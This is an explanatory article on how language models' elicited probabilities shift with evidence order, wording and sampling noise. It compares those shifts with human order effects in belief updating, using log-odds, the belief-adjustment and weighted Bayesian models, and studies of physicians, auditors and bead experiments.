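# Order effects and instability in probability judgments from language models

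## What it means for a model's probability to be stable

People increasingly ask language models how likely a hypothesis is given some experimental results, or how likely an event is to happen before a given date. The number a model gives in reply is an *elicited probability*. It is stable if it stays the same when the user changes something irrelevant to the question. An *order effect* is a change in the probability that comes only from rearranging the same evidence or questions. A *framing effect* is a change that comes only from rewording the prompt without altering the relevant facts. *Sampling noise* is variation between runs of the same model on the same prompt.

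In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked several models whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, a question from the forecasting website Metaculus. Suppose a user asks a model the same question and adds three pieces of evidence: one of the companies doubled its revenue last year, a competitor has cut its prices, and a large customer has signed a long contract. The user then asks again, with small variations. The answers below are invented for illustration.

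| What the user does | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Asks for the first time | 62% |
| Runs the same prompt three more times | 60%, 65%, 62% |
| Lists the three items in reverse order | 55% |
| Asks "what is the chance that" instead of "will" | 68% |

The user now has six answers to one question, running from 55% to 68%, and no fact about the companies changed along the way. Someone who had asked only once would have seen one of the six and had no hint of the others. The items in this example are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so a reader could shuffle them and lose nothing. (Monthly sales figures would be different, since their order shows a trend.)

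### Three ways to get a probability out of a model

At each step, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At zero it takes the most probable token, and at one it draws at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Researchers can get a probability from several points in this process. Pal and colleagues used three methods because they saw no consensus on which is best.

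The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for it. Pal and colleagues told the model to end its analysis with a probability in a fixed format, such as 0.75, and then had it repeat only the number in a second turn.

A researcher can instead read the probability of an answer token. The prompt asks the model to reply only with T if the event will happen or F if it won't, and the researcher divides the probability of T by the sum of the probabilities of T and F. If the model gives T a probability of 0.30, F 0.10, and the rest to other tokens, the result is 75%, whichever letter the model prints.

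A researcher can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Pal and colleagues drew 100 responses at temperature one and measured the share that agreed with the model's temperature-zero answer, using a second model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. They did this for quiz, coding and mathematics questions. For a forecast, the equivalent is the share of answers that predict "yes". With 100 responses, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

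Practical limits often determine how researchers measure a model's probability. Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, so researchers count how often the model gives each answer instead. In one of Pal and colleagues' experiments, on diabetes diagnosis, the models often refused to state a number, so the researchers used the probabilities of the T and F tokens.

The three methods need not agree. Wagner and Abend (2025) explain why in *Express Your Doubts*, using the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If a model merely continues a sentence about a toss, the probability it gives to "heads" reflects how such sentences tend to end in its training text, which is only loosely related to how the coin lands. If the user asks for a prediction, the best policy is to answer "heads" every time, which is right in 60% of tosses, whereas mixing answers 60 to 40 would be right in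 only 52%. A good predictor therefore puts almost all its probability on "heads", and nearly 100% of its answers are "heads" when the question is repeated. The correct answer is 60% only when the user asks for the probability of heads. The later stages of training reward single good responses, so they push models towards answering as predictors.

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, observed this pattern in GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model. Each model flipped a coin ten times, five of them with the word "fair" in the prompt. Both returned heads every time, with an average token probability of at least 0.998. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models can state the right probabilities for a coin or a die and still produce heavily biased flips and rolls. In the first study, DeepSeek also rolled a four ten times out of ten, although the token for four had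 an average probability of only 0.3 under one prompt and 0.593 under the other. If the rolls had followed those probabilities, the chance of ten fours in a row would have been less than one in five thousand. Some step between the reported probabilities and the printed answer probably made four more likely.

The gap also shows up in ordinary prose. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3.3-70B, now an old model, statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff and asked how likely it was that a worker named Sam had anxiety. With multiple-choice options, the model put 99.96% of its probability on the correct option, which was 11%. In an open conversation with the same statistics, it defended the claim that anxiety was the most prevalent of the conditions, then calculated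 a higher probability for burnout (14.56%) than for anxiety (10.54%).

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that when a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of its first token doesn't measure the probability of the answer it eventually reaches.

Wagner and Abend conclude that, unless someone trains a separate estimator, asking the model to state its probability is the theoretically sound method. Their argument establishes that a written number is the right kind of answer, but not that the number is a good estimate. The model samples the number token by token, as it does any other text. To write "65%", it draws a 6 and then a 5, though other digits were possible at each step. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities,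 instead of relying on a single draw.

The probabilities that models write out are also coarse. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected 13,056 stated probabilities from each of several models and found fewer than 100 distinct values per model. A small change in the prompt may therefore leave the answer unchanged or move it from one frequently used round number to the next.

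### Log-odds, decibans and why order should not matter

The size of a shift in probability, and the shift a perfect reasoner would have made, are easier to express in log-odds than in percentages. The odds of a claim are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, new evidence multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. This is the same as adding the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the log-odds.

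The unit for such sums, the *deciban* (dB), comes from wartime codebreaking. The value in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds, so odds of 10 to 1 are 10 dB and even odds are 0 dB. One deciban takes a probability from 50% to about 56%, but from 95% only to about 96%. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, traces the name to Banbury, where a printer made the codebreakers' scoring sheets. Good, who had been Alan Turing's statistical assistant, thought a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change that human intuition can notice. The spread in the opening example, from 55% to 68%, is 2.4 dB. Real evidence would have the same effect if it were about 1.7 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false.

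In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, written during the Second World War, Turing (2015) uses made-up statistics to calculate the odds that a man died of heart failure. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, or −6 dB. This man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Two thirds of men who die of heart failure die in bed, compared with a quarter of other men, so dying in bed has a likelihood ratio of 8/3 and adds 4.3 dB. The father's death adds 3.8 dB and the ground-floor bedroom adds 10 dB. The total is about 12 dB, or 16 to 1 in favour of heart failure.

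Nothing in this sum depends on which fact comes first. For two pieces of evidence A and B:

log-odds after A, then B = starting log-odds + log LR(A) + log LR(B)

log-odds after B, then A = starting log-odds + log LR(B) + log LR(A)

Here LR stands for likelihood ratio. The right-hand sides are equal because addition commutes, and so a person who follows Bayes' rule must end in the same place by either route. Here are Turing's three facts in two orders:

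| | Bed, father, bedroom | Bedroom, father, bed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −6.0 dB (20%) | −6.0 dB (20%) |
| After one fact | −1.8 dB (40%) | 4.0 dB (71%) |
| After two | 2.0 dB (62%) | 7.8 dB (86%) |
| After three | 12.0 dB (94%) | 12.0 dB (94%) |

In this table, the death in bed counts for 4.3 dB on the log-odds scale whether it comes first or last. It moves the probability by 20 points when it comes first and by only about 8 when it comes last, which can be mistaken for a preference for early evidence. An order effect exists only if the bottom row differs between orders.

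Turing assumed that the facts were independent, both among men who died of heart failure and among the rest. Without that assumption, how much each fact contributes can depend on the order, because a second fact that largely repeats the first adds little. The total doesn't change even when the facts overlap, because the probability of seeing both is the same whichever one a person reads first. This holds as long as the order itself carries no information.

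Igoe and colleagues used this arithmetic to measure how models weigh evidence. They showed models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 experimental results, one after another, and asked for a probability each time. The difference between successive log-odds, in decibans, is the weight the model gave to the latest result. They reason that if stated probabilities behave like beliefs, reordering a fixed set of results should not change the final answer.

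The method works poorly at the ends of the probability scale. An answer of 100% has infinite log-odds, so no finite amount of evidence can move it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reports this problem in practice. When a model starts at 100%, a supporting fact cannot raise the answer, so the fact's influence cannot be measured.

### Shifts, noise and error

The four identical runs in the opening example gave 62%, 60%, 65% and 62%, with an average of about 62% and a standard deviation of about 2 points. This variation is random, so averaging reduces it. The mean of 16 runs would typically vary by only half a point. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) gives a real example, although for a score of business optimism rather than a probability. An OpenAI model produced each of 6,075 forecasts three times from the same prompt. The standard deviation between runs averaged 2.22, on a score that averaged 56.6,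 and the random part made up 1.5% of the variance in the final scores. However, these figures cover only runs made close together. The vendor can replace the model behind a product name without notice, and the same prompt may then give different numbers for reasons other than chance.

Averaging repeated runs does not remove a systematic shift. If the reversed list of evidence tends to produce 55%, a thousand runs of that list will establish 55% very precisely, but the only way to discover the shift is to change the order. Each order also needs more than one run, because a single answer of 55% could be an unlucky draw. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is improbable in the example, but a shift of 3 points would be hard to tell from noise with one run of each.

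Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated a shift in probability that contains no sampling noise. They took the answers that five open models had given to quiz questions and computed the probability each model assigned to its own answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the original prompt, which also asked for a confidence rating.

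Wording also shifts the probabilities that models write, though it can be hard to tell which shifts are mistakes. Jhang introduced the same new fact either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 model configurations, the "learned" version moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points further in the expected direction. A sensible person also discounts hearsay, so some of that difference may be right, and Jhang makes no claim about how far the models should have moved. Changing the answer format is a cleaner test because the facts stay the same. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number, the average movement changed by between −13.7 and +0.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

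A stable probability can still be wrong. A model that answers 90% every time, in any order and any wording, is perfectly stable even if the events it is asked about happen only 30% of the time. Detecting this error requires knowing the outcomes. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, point out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 give the same yes-or-no prediction. Their Brier scores differ widely, at about 0.20 and 0.003 if the event happens, and 0.30 and 0.90 if it doesn't.

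Raw scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Li and colleagues took questions from the betting site Polymarket, and on those from after the models' training cutoffs, always stating the overall frequency of "yes" scored about 0.216. Four Claude models from 2025, since superseded, scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the same questions.

The Brier score also mixes calibration with *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen. In Igoe and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four. But their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that neither model scored significantly better than it would have by always answering 50%.

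When a model's answers to a question vary randomly, the expected Brier score of a single answer is higher than the score of their average by exactly the variance of the answers. A standard deviation of 2 percentage points adds a negligible 0.0004, but a standard deviation of 10 points adds 0.01, which is nearly a third of the best Claude model's lead over the constant forecast in Li and colleagues' data.

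## How people adjust beliefs as evidence arrives

Order effects also appear in people's probability judgments. In 1998, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues asked 315 physicians how likely it was that a woman with a certain complaint had an infection. The average first estimate was 67%. Among physicians who then read her history and physical examination, the average rose to 78%, then fell to 51% after they saw a laboratory test. Among those who saw the laboratory test first, it fell to 44%, then rose to 59% after they read the history and examination.

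The same file therefore led to averages 8 percentage points apart. The laboratory test moved the log-odds by 5.3 dB when it came last and by 4.1 dB when it came first. The history and examination also moved them slightly more when they came last, by 2.6 dB instead of 2.4 dB. Psychologists call extra weight on the latest items *recency* and extra weight on the earliest items *primacy*.

### The belief-adjustment model

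The best-known theory of these effects is the *belief-adjustment model*, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model a person holds a current belief, which serves as an anchor, and adjusts it when a new item of evidence arrives:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ is the strength of the belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sₖ₋₁ is its strength just before. The term s(xₖ) is the person's own rating of the item, R is the reference point for that rating, and wₖ is the weight of the adjustment.

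Hogarth and Einhorn allow two ways of encoding evidence, which differ in the reference point R. A person who *evaluates* an item judges whether it supports or contradicts the hypothesis, so the rating runs from −1 to +1 and R = 0. A person who *estimates* judges what level of belief the item suggests and compares that with the current belief, so the rating runs from 0 to 1 and R = Sₖ₋₁. Suppose someone who is 80% sure that a company will meet its sales target reads a report that, taken alone, would suggest 60%. An evaluator may count the report as mild support and raise their belief, while an estimator lowers it because 60% is below 80%.

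The weight wₖ depends on the current belief Sₖ₋₁ through a *contrast rule*. For evidence below the reference point, wₖ = αSₖ₋₁, and for evidence above it, wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁). The constants α and β, between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Negative evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive evidence raises a weak belief more than a strong one.

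Take an evaluator who starts at 0.5, has α = β = 1, and receives one item rated +0.5 and one rated −0.5:

| | Positive item first | Negative item first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one item | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| After both | 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 |

Under Bayes' rule, two equal and opposite pieces of evidence cancel, so the answer is 0.5 in either order. In the table, the first item moves the log-odds by 4.8 dB and the second moves them by 7.0 dB, in either order. The second has a larger effect because the first has just pushed the belief the other way.

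For one positive and one negative item, the gap between the two orders is αβ times the product of the two ratings, ignoring signs, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap doesn't depend on the starting belief. It grows with the strength of the evidence and disappears only if α or β is zero, meaning the person ignores all negative or all positive evidence.

An evaluator shows no order effect if all the items point the same way. Each positive item multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − S, by a fixed factor of 1 − βs(x), and the product is the same in any order. Similarly, each negative item multiplies S by a fixed factor.

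For estimators, by contrast, R = Sₖ₋₁, so the equation becomes a weighted average of the old belief and the new item, and each new item reduces the weight of the earlier ones. If the weight w stays constant, two items rated a and b produce a gap of w²(b − a) between the two orders. An estimator should therefore show recency even when both items support the hypothesis, as long as one supports it more than the other.

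### One judgment at the end, or one after every item

An experimenter can ask for a judgment after every item (*step-by-step*) or only after the last one (*end-of-sequence*). Hogarth and Einhorn argued that this choice changes how people process the evidence. People who judge step by step have to adjust after each item, while those who answer only once can anchor on the opening items and combine the rest into a single adjustment, which favours the opening items. But combining is hard when the items are long or unfamiliar, and people then adjust item by item even when asked for only one answer. In long series, people tire and become less sensitive to each new item, which also favours the early items.

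These assumptions lead to the following predictions, where a short series has up to about a dozen items:

| Evidence | Judgment after each item | Judgment only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Mixed, short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| All on one side, short series, simple items | No order effect | Primacy |
| All on one side, short series, complex items | No order effect | No order effect |
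| Long series | Tends to primacy | Tends to primacy |

A classic finding about first impressions fits the first row. As *Learning about causal relations that change over time* recounts, people judge someone more favourably when a description lists good traits before bad ones than when the order is reversed. Each trait is a single word, and people give one overall judgment.

### Tests with auditors and other professionals

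Auditors are natural subjects because they gather evidence about a company's accounts piece by piece. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) reports four experiments in which 251 experienced auditors judged detailed audit scenarios. Order made no significant difference when the evidence was all positive or all negative. With mixed evidence, the third experiment found an order effect only among auditors who answered step by step, while the fourth also found one among those who answered once at the end. Tubbs and colleagues count these results as support for the model. The results support the contrast between one-sided and mixed evidence well, but they are weaker support for the model's predictions about response mode. Detailed scenarios ought to count as complex, and the model predicts recency for complex evidence even when people answer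 only at the end, which the third experiment did not find.

Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, found much the same with 120 MBA students who had to value an asset. One-sided information had no order effect, and mixed information produced a recency effect whether the students answered along the way or only at the end. An earlier version of the theory predicted that people respond more strongly to one-sided information when they take it in all at once than item by item, but the students' answers did not differ significantly between the two.

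A later study is harder to reconcile with the idea that one-sided evidence is immune to order effects. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) found recency with conflicting evidence, and more of it when the two items lay further apart in subjective value. Both findings agree with the model. But when the same people judged several combinations, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on the distance between the items, whether or not they agreed in direction. The researchers describe this as contrary to previous theory. It contradicts the prediction for evaluators but matches the averaging formula for estimators, where the gap depends on b − a and not on the direction of the evidence. It may also explain the earlier null results, because two items on the same side usually lie closer together than two on opposite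 sides, which would make any order effect smaller and easier to miss.

Training and experience have not reliably protected people from order effects. The 1993 participants still showed recency after training in how to understand the task and assess the evidence. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants learned by trial and error, with feedback, to classify planes as hostile or commercial from their route and an identification signal. The results still generally followed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that order affected experienced tax professionals judging ambiguous tax treatments, but not inexperienced ones. The client's preference swayed only the inexperienced group.

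*A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference* describes human judgments with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which changing the order of two operations can change the result. Across three experiments, ordinary probability theory accounted for people's judgments better as they became familiar with a task. Familiarity with one task may differ from years in a profession, which often teach someone what to expect from the first page of a file.

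The belief-adjustment model also assumes that a person gives an item the same rating wherever it appears. Work with Patriot air defence officers, which Adelman describes in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, casts doubt on this assumption. In a simulator, experienced officers reinterpreted the same information when it arrived in a different sequence. They showed primacy when they could explain away the latest item and recency when they couldn't. The contrast rule alone can't account for this reinterpretation, because it changes only an item's weight.

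In 2005, Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington reviewed the accounting studies in *Belief Revision in Accounting*. They describe some of the earlier results as mixed and note that most studies examine each variable in isolation, ignoring how variables interact. This gap matters for a theory whose predictions depend on combinations of response mode, length and complexity.

### Weighting the prior and the evidence separately

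An evaluator in the belief-adjustment model can avoid order effects with mixed evidence only by ignoring half of it. It is therefore awkward as a yardstick for someone who reasons almost correctly. The *weighted Bayesian model* starts from Bayes' rule instead and adds two weights:

new log-odds = ω₁ × old log-odds + ω₂ × evidence

The evidence term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as in Turing's sums. When ω₁ = ω₂ = 1, the equation is Bayes' rule. The *prior weight* ω₁ controls how much of their earlier belief a person keeps each time new evidence arrives, and ω₂ controls how strongly they react to that evidence. Researchers can estimate both weights from a series of probabilities stated by a person or a language model.

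After two items, A and then B, the equation gives:

log-odds = ω₁² × start + ω₁ω₂ × A + ω₂ × B

The equation has been applied once to B and twice to A, so A carries an extra factor of ω₁. If ω₁ is below 1, A shrinks and the later item has more weight, which is recency. If ω₁ is above 1, A grows and the earlier item has more weight, which is primacy. Subtracting the result for the opposite order leaves ω₂(1 − ω₁)(B − A). This is zero when ω₁ = 1, whatever the value of ω₂, so a person who overreacts or underreacts equally to all evidence makes an error but shows no order effect.

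Here is the arithmetic for a person who starts at 50% and receives one item worth +6 dB and one worth −3 dB:

| Weights | +6 dB first | −3 dB first |
|---|---|---|
| ω₁ = 1, ω₂ = 1 (Bayes' rule) | 67% | 67% |
| ω₁ = 1, ω₂ = 0.5 | 59% | 59% |
| ω₁ = 0.8, ω₂ = 1 | 60% | 70% |
| ω₁ = 1.2, ω₂ = 1 | 72% | 63% |

The second row is off by 8 points but perfectly stable. The formula also predicts an order effect when two pieces of evidence support the same side but differ in strength. This agrees with the 1993 finding and contradicts the evaluator's version of belief adjustment.

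The discount compounds over a longer series. With ω₁ = 0.88, the first of eight items has 41% of the weight of the last. A prior weight below 1 also limits confidence, because the discount eventually removes as much at each step as the new item adds. If each item contributes e decibans after weighting, the log-odds never pass e/(1 − ω₁), whereas under Bayes' rule they would keep rising.

### The bead experiment

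Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, designed an experiment to test these predictions. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to what one knew before the latest evidence, which in this model corresponds to ω₁ < 1. Participants saw two boxes of beads, one mostly blue and one mostly green. They knew the ratio of the majority colour to the other, which was 51:49, 60:40 or 90:10. The computer secretly picked one box at random and drew eight beads from it. Participants stated a probability before the first bead and after each one. Honest answers earned the highest expected payment.

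The researchers paired each sequence with its reverse, so if one had most of its majority-colour beads near the beginning, the other had them near the end. Bayes' rule gives both sequences the same final probability, but the weighted model can give very different ones. In the most lopsided pairs, five majority beads come either before or after three minority beads. For the 60:40 boxes, with the weights that Ashinoff and colleagues chose to illustrate the model (ω₁ = 0.88 and ω₂ = 0.51), a person would end at about 50% if the majority beads came first and about 63% if they came last, compared with the correct answer of 69%.

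The 151 participants in the first study showed recency. They gave the correct box a higher final probability when the majority beads came late, and the difference grew as the sequences became more lopsided. A bead that agreed with their current belief tended to move the log-odds less when that belief was already strong, which fits a prior weight (ω₁) below 1. The best of ten versions of the model had a single ω₁ for each person and a separate ω₂ for each bead ratio. People with lower ω₁ showed more recency, with a rank correlation of about −0.6, but both measures come from the same answers, so the correlation mainly confirms that the model fits. A second study, with 91 people in its main sample, replicated the key results.

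Forgetting can't easily explain this, because the screen kept a record of every bead drawn. Ashinoff and colleagues considered one of two reasons to be that participants believed the box could change. If the experimenter might have swapped the boxes halfway through, it would be reasonable to give the early beads less weight, and the order of the beads would matter. The instructions said that the box stayed the same, but participants could have doubted it.

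The other reason is that people may remember their earlier belief only vaguely. Someone who can't recall whether they were at 70% or 80% should rely less on that number and more on the newest bead. If this account is right, people who give less weight to their prior (a lower ω₁) should also be less consistent. Across the 267 participants in both studies, people with lower prior weights did give more variable answers to identical stretches of beads, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because adding random error to the answers in simulations did not systematically distort the estimates of ω₁. The correlation is consistent with the vague-memory account but doesn't prove it.

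### Who shows the order effect

An average prior weight below 1 could mean that nearly everyone discounts their prior beliefs a little or that a few people discount them heavily. The experiment in Sarnoff (2025), *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, can distinguish these cases because each participant saw the same evidence in several orders. A wheel picked one of two decks of cards, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. The participant then saw four cards, drawn one at a time with replacement, and stated a probability after each. The majority colour made up 60% of each deck in some treatments and 80% in others.

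The informative sequences have three cards of one colour and one of the other. With the 60% decks and even starting odds, the average answer was about 10 percentage points lower when the odd card came last than when it came second or third. The difference between second and third place was only 1 point. The 10-point average combines two groups. Order made essentially no difference for 33 of the 47 participants. The other 14 gave answers 38 points lower on average when the odd card came last, and their answers often fell below 50%, favouring the wrong deck even though three of the four cards pointed to the right one. With the 80% decks, the answers of 11 of 48 participants depended on order.

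Order dependence was thus large but occurred in only between a quarter and a third of the people analysed. Sarnoff recruited 60 people for each treatment and excluded those who made basic mistakes in at least half of their decisions, such as moving in the wrong direction or ignoring the starting probability. Some of those excluded may well have been order-dependent too, but even if all were, the share would be 45% with the 60% decks and 38% with the 80% decks.

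A constant prior weight also has trouble explaining these results. In the weighted Bayesian model, moving the odd card from second to third place should change the log-odds by ω₁ times as much as moving it from third to last. With ω₁ = 0.88 the two changes would be nearly equal, but Sarnoff found changes of 1 point and 10 points. A difference that large would require an ω₁ of around 0.1, and a person with that prior weight would forget almost everything at each step. The contrast rule does little better with weak evidence like this. The order-dependent participants seem to overreact to a card that breaks the pattern, then return to their earlier estimate as soon as another card restores it.

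Both models assume that a person's current belief sums up everything they have seen so far, and Sarnoff tested this directly. If the assumption holds, someone who has reached 70% by watching cards should react to the next card just as someone who started at 70% would. Sarnoff gave the same participants one-card problems whose starting probabilities matched, exactly or closely, the ones they had stated earlier. In sequences where the odd card came second or third, answers after four cards were higher than in the matching one-card problems, by 6.9 points with the 60% decks and 13.6 points with the 80% decks. The cards drawn so far stayed on the screen, and Sarnoff suggests that participants judged the whole collection afresh instead of updating their last answer.

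An estimated ω₁ can describe how a group's answers drift towards recent evidence without describing what any one person does. In Sarnoff's 60% treatment, a 38-point effect in 30% of participants is enough to produce the 10-point average. Ashinoff and colleagues also found wide variation between people, some of whom had prior weights above 1. The 8-point gap between the physicians' averages could come from a small change in most physicians' answers or a large change in a few.

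## What happens when the same evidence is reordered

To test a language model for order effects, a researcher has to change the position of a piece of evidence and nothing else. Igoe and colleagues did this with EDB-Bio, their collection of 96,000 claims about biology. A typical claim is that a specific drug reduces the activity of a specific gene in one line of cancer cells. Each claim comes with results from related experiments. The result of one further experiment, withheld from the model, determines whether the claim counts as true.

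To test the effect of order, Igoe and colleagues put one convincing result in favour of a claim first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and always appeared in the same order. The model read the whole list and answered once. They repeated this for 768 claims, a third about the effects of drugs on genes, a third about the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and a third about links between genetic variants and human traits.

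They tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open model Qwen3, along with three versions of Qwen3 that they had trained on EDB-Bio and named Ibis0. Two of these versions write out a probability, while the third, the classifier, has a different final layer that outputs it directly. The table shows how much higher the log-odds were, on average, when the convincing result came first than when it came in one of the three later places. Positive numbers mean primacy. The last column applies the same shift to a probability of 50%, where it changes the probability most.

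| Model | Advantage of first place | Change from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 dB | +5.8 points |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 dB | +4.0 points |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 dB | +1.2 points |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 dB | +1.0 points |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.03 dB | −0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 dB | −1.6 points |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 dB | −1.6 points |

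Earlier evidence had more influence on four models (primacy), later evidence had more influence on two (recency), and GPT-5.6-Sol showed no order effect on average. In the non-reasoning version of Ibis0, a convincing result had as much influence in tenth place as in first, so comparing only those two positions would have missed the order effect.

As with the physicians who read the same file in two orders, the average effect can be small even when individual answers change a lot. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6-Sol, −0.29 to +0.23 dB, is nearly three times as wide as the one for Claude Opus 5. With 768 claims, that width implies that the effect of being placed first had a standard deviation of almost 4 dB across claims. Some of this is sampling noise, and small changes near the ends of the scale could explain much of the rest, since a move from 2% to 1% is already 3 dB. Still, a user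 with a single question may see a much larger shift than the average, in either direction.

### Reasoning before the answer

The two versions of Qwen3 in the table differ only in whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and so do the two versions of Ibis0 that write out probabilities. Reasoning lowered the advantage of evidence shown first by 0.49 dB in Qwen3 and by 0.45 dB in Ibis0. Either change would move a probability of 50% by a little under 3 percentage points. The estimate for Qwen3 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.96 dB, so the evidence for this effect comes mainly from Ibis0, where the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.54 dB. Reasoning didn't make Ibis0 less biased overall, because it turned a primacy effect of 0.18 dB into a recency effect of 0.27 dB.

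Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found that reasoning had a similar effect in a game that both people and models played. Each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one.

Guiomar and colleagues used the players' choices to estimate how much weight each player gave to earlier and later rounds. Their memory parameter is zero if all rounds count equally, positive if earlier rounds count less, and negative if they count more. The best players had values near zero, while the weakest models were often far from zero in either direction. Longer reasoning usually moved a model closer to zero. In one game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around round 11. The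 estimated memory of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, also shifted to A when the model reasoned at length, but continued to favour C when it reasoned briefly.

In simulations of an otherwise ideal player of this game, a strong bias in either direction reduced the share of correct final choices by 17 to 21 percentage points, solely because the player used the evidence poorly. However, Guiomar and colleagues didn't reorder any evidence, so the parameter is inferred from choices and doesn't directly measure an order effect. It is also hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random.

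When a prompt states exactly how reliable each piece of evidence is, some recent models give almost the same answer however the evidence is arranged. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on six reports about a hidden fact, three from each of two sources. The prompt also gave the starting probability and the reliability of the reports, so each of the 2,976 cases had an exact Bayesian answer. One version listed the reports in order of arrival, and another grouped them by source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both set to reason a little, were nearly exact with the ungrouped list. With the grouped list, they came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact answer in at least 2,970 cases.

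Grouping did affect two cheaper models that answered without a reasoning step. At one of the four settings, it made Claude Haiku 5.5 slightly less accurate and GPT-6 Luna slightly more accurate. The difference between the two pairs of models could come from reasoning, general ability or both. Shao and colleagues' cases are also arithmetic exercises, whereas a model reading EDB-Bio has to judge for itself how much weight to give a laboratory result.

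### When results point in opposite directions

The position test contains only one informative result, so it can't show how models combine conflicting evidence. To test this, Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with a refuting one that reversed the direction of the effect but kept the other details the same. They showed each model the two results separately and together. If the two results add up on the log-odds scale, the shift from the pair equals the sum of the separate shifts. They averaged the answers from both orders of the pair to cancel out order effects. The test used 256 claims from each of two areas and left out the genetic-variant claims because the catalogue behind them doesn't record failures to find a link.

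| Model | Gap between the pair and the sum | Same gap measured from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.26 dB | 1.5 points |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.94 dB | 5.4 points |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.98 dB | 5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.55 dB | 8.8 points |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 2.87 dB | 16 points |
| Ibis0, classifier | 4.16 dB | 22 points |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 7.54 dB | 35 points |

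Most of these gaps are much larger than the position effects, but a gap can arise even if a model handles the pair sensibly. Suppose the supporting result alone adds 6 dB and the refuting result alone subtracts only 2 dB, for a sum of +4 dB. If the model returns to its starting point when given both, which is reasonable for two equal and opposite results, the gap is 4 dB. The mistake is then in how the model responds to single results.

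Training made the models more accurate but not always more consistent. Igoe and colleagues rewarded low Brier scores when training the two Ibis0 versions that write out probabilities, and used a related logarithmic penalty to train the classifier. The classifier became the most accurate model in the study. Its Brier score was 0.177, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, and it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 82% of the time. But it also had the largest primacy effect and a larger gap on conflicting pairs than GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude Opus 5. An order effect of 1 dB adds at most about 0.003 to the expected Brier score if its direction is unrelated to the truth, so it is hard to detect from accuracy scores.

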